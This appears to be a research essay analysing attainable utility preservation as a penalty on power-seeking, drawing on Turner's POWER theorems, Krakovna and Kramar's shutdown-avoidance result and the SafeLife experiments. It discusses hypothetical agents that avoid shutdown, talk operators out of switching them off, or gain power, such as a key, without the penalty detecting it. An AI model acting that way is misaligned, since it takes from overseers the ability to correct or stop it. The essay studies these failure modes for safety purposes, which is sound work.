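If a learned penalty is supposed to track the agent's real options, it is wrong when it misses options the agent hasn't learned to use. A box in a corner is stuck whether or not the agent has learned to move boxes. In the 2022 formalization by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, the assistant follows the best possible policy once it learns its objective, so every lost option counts, including those it doesn't yet know how to use. Gained options count too. An agent with the key can open the door even if it hasn't learned to,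 and it could discover this with one lucky step. A designer who takes this view should train the auxiliary policies longer, make them explore more, or start the value table with high values so that the agent tries the door.

Learned values look much better as a description of what the agent can do now. Turner and colleagues make the case for this in an appendix. Some policy has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Optimal value ignores how hard it is to find the best policy. They therefore define a second version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, which can be written, for γ below 1, as

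$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R)}(s')\right]$$

where pol(R) is the best policy the agent knows for the reward R, and s′ is the next state under that policy. If the agent knows the optimal policy for every reward, this is the same as ordinary POWER.

Their example has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. The agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the third or the fourth.

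With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, going left gives a POWER of 0.67, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Going right gives 0.75 for an agent that can reach all three end states there, but 0.50 for an agent that knows of only the fifth state. Going right is therefore a gain of 0.08 over going left under exact values, but a loss of 0.17 under values that are accurate for the limited agent.

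Exact values can also miss gains in power that matter a great deal in practice. Suppose an agent at a keyboard could open a locked account by typing the right password. An agent following the optimal policy would type it, so the agent's optimal value already includes the benefit of access. Finding the password written on a note doesn't change that value, but it may sharply raise the value of the best policy the agent knows, and a learned penalty could detect that increase.

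Learned values may well describe the agent better today, but problems arise when the agent improves. Turner and colleagues note that a limited agent can gain power by moving to a state where the policies it knows achieve more, or by learning better policies. AUP penalizes only the first kind of gain. It compares an action with a no-op using the same learned values, so an improvement that raises both values equally cancels out.

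In the key example, the agent takes the key without a penalty and later learns what the door does. Waiting with the key is now worth 8.48, and returning it, if that takes one step, is worth 7.83. The stepwise baseline therefore gives a penalty of 0.65 for returning the key and none for keeping it, which discourages the agent from giving up power it gained without a penalty.

A designer could update the auxiliary values after each round of training and compare the agent's total power with a record from the start of deployment. This would catch power gained through learning, but it would also penalize the agent for getting better at its job. SafeLife's auxiliary values were fixed before task training, so they didn't describe the final agent's abilities either.

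A safety penalty should reflect what the agent will be able to do at any point while people rely on the penalty. If the agent will keep learning, a penalty of zero today is not a good reason to let it take the key.

### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the theorems about optimal policies apply to trained agents. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function chosen at random from those for which its behavior in training was optimal. They then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on but can't reach any state it visited in training.

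Training places no limits on the rewards in these new states. If shutting down is best under a compatible reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the high reward again and again. The swapped function is still compatible, since no training reward has changed. If there are n such states and γ is high enough, avoiding shutdown is better under at least n out of every n + 1 compatible reward functions, or 91% of them when n is ten.

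Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the earlier theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They show that many kinds of decision-making, including some that are far from optimal, lead to power-seeking as long as changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect the agent's choices.

Neither result is about AUP, but Krakovna and Kramar's raises a problem for learned penalties. It predicts that agents will avoid shutdown in states unlike any they saw in training. If the auxiliary values come from the same training environment, the agent has had no chance to learn them in those states, so the penalty would have to generalize correctly where the agent's goal may fail to.

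The prediction depends on strong assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealization, that agents are optimal, with another, that they have a goal compatible with training. It also urges caution about all of these theorems, citing Turner's later argument that trained agents don't optimize reward. On that view, reward strengthens whatever led to it but need not become something the agent wants. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Turner had already called maximizing an objective an unnatural way to think about alignment.

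This criticism doesn't affect the inequality. Average optimal value still measures what an agent could achieve, whatever its goal. But the criticism weakens the inference that a penalized agent will stay within limits. The SafeLife agents received the penalty only during training, as part of their reward, and their finished policies didn't compute it before acting. If such an agent came across its first key after training, its behavior would depend on what it had learned to do in situations that seemed similar. The gridworld planners had an advantage because they computed the penalty each time they chose an action.

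### Why AUP worked in SafeLife

If AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife by preserving the agent's options, the result would be some evidence that AUP can limit power. But the reduction has at least two other possible explanations.

*Attainable Utility Preservation* argues for preserving options, meaning the ability to pursue many different goals rather than to reach particular states. A penalty on lost options should be small for moves the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues do report that AUP incurred little penalty for moving crates around, but they give no figures.

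The agent's ability to create living cells counts against this explanation. The agent can probably rebuild the shape of many broken patterns in gray, and the encoder works from grayscale pictures, in which a gray block may look much like a green one. An exact penalty would then treat some of the damage as nearly reversible, but the learned penalty discouraged that damage.

The reward shaping that Turner and colleagues suggest could explain why AUP learned quickly and earned so much task reward, but it is less clear why shaping would protect green cells. The best-understood shaping rewards cancel out over a round trip, so they don't change which policy is best. AUP can change the best policy because it penalizes both halves of a round trip.

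Faster completion might reduce damage by giving the agent less time to cause it. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were 67% as long as PPO's, with 39% of the side effects. AUP therefore caused about 58% as much damage per step, so shorter episodes can't explain the whole reduction if damage grows in proportion to time. In append-still, AUP's episodes were longer than PPO's and still had fewer side effects.

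The remaining possibility is that the learned penalty discourages changes to the environment in general. Noise in the Q-values penalizes every action except the no-op, and an encoder that responds to how the board looks adds a penalty for changing it. The agent then avoids changes that don't earn task reward, even if the Q-values are inaccurate and don't measure its options.

The naive penalty also punishes the agent for changing cells. It failed in append-spawn, but its starting-state baseline alone could explain that failure.

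A fairer comparison would include a penalty that counts the cells that differ between acting and doing nothing, either one step later or after a short rollout. Turner and colleagues didn't test one. If it did as well as AUP in append-spawn, we wouldn't need options to explain the result. The random projection's good results in that task already suggest that we don't, since its auxiliary reward is close to a measure of brightness.

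The simplest explanation of these results is probably that the learned penalty acts as a general penalty on disturbance, although the experiments can't rule out the other two explanations. Such a penalty could be very useful for protecting vases and green cells. It would track power poorly, because an agent can gain a great deal of power while disturbing very little, as with the key. The four SafeLife tasks don't test for this, since they have no off-switch and nothing comparable to the key.

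### Distant effects and other people

In June 2021, Turner added a caveat to *Attainable Utility Preservation* (AUP). When an agent moves around and handles nearby objects, its side effects change its auxiliary values, but effects on the other side of the world may not. Turner therefore expected AUP to work poorly for agents that don't act through a body.

A learned penalty can miss or underweight effects that are far from the agent. If the auxiliary reward depends on the agent's observations, as it did in SafeLife, an effect that never changes those observations or the agent's future options can't change the auxiliary values. Discounting also reduces the weight of effects that take a long time to reach the agent. At the SafeLife γ of 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5% as much as an immediate one. More accurate Q-values would solve neither problem. SafeLife is a poor test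 of distance because the agent's 25 × 25 window covers nearly all of a 26 × 26 test board.

The people affected may be distant too, or the agent may have no use for what they lose. On AXRP, Turner explained that AUP measures the agent's abilities partly because it is hard to specify what a person can do. Using the agent's abilities as a substitute makes sense if people can still correct the agent and use it for their own ends, since they then keep much of what it can do for them. It makes less sense if the agent can resist correction, which is what makes its power worrying. Turner and colleagues also write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

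Turner said in the same interview that AUP doesn't help much against manipulation, except where manipulating people is a way to gain power, and that a sufficiently capable AUP agent shouldn't be called corrigible. An agent that talks its operators out of switching it off may leave its auxiliary values almost unchanged, especially if those values were already calculated on the assumption that it will stay on.

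### Scores in place of values

In 2026, Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaced the auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary scores and adjusted λ in response to observed failures. This avoids having to learn a Q-function for each auxiliary reward, but it is unclear whether the penalty still measures power.

A learned penalty tracks power only if the learned scores do. The average absolute difference in scores is still at least the absolute change in the average score. If each score estimates how well the agent could pursue some goal from then on, the average score estimates power. If the scores rate politeness or code style, the penalty measures how far an action departs from the baseline in politeness or code style. A score could also rate power directly, for example by rating how much access an action gives the agent. The penalty would then be only as good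 as the rater's judgment, and a rater without information about the door would make the same mistake about the key as the learner did.

Adjusting λ in response to failures can't correct this. If every learned value function scores taking the key the same as waiting, the penalty is zero however large λ is. Taking the key also causes no immediate failure, so if λ falls whenever nothing goes wrong, the agent will face a weaker penalty by the time it finds the door.
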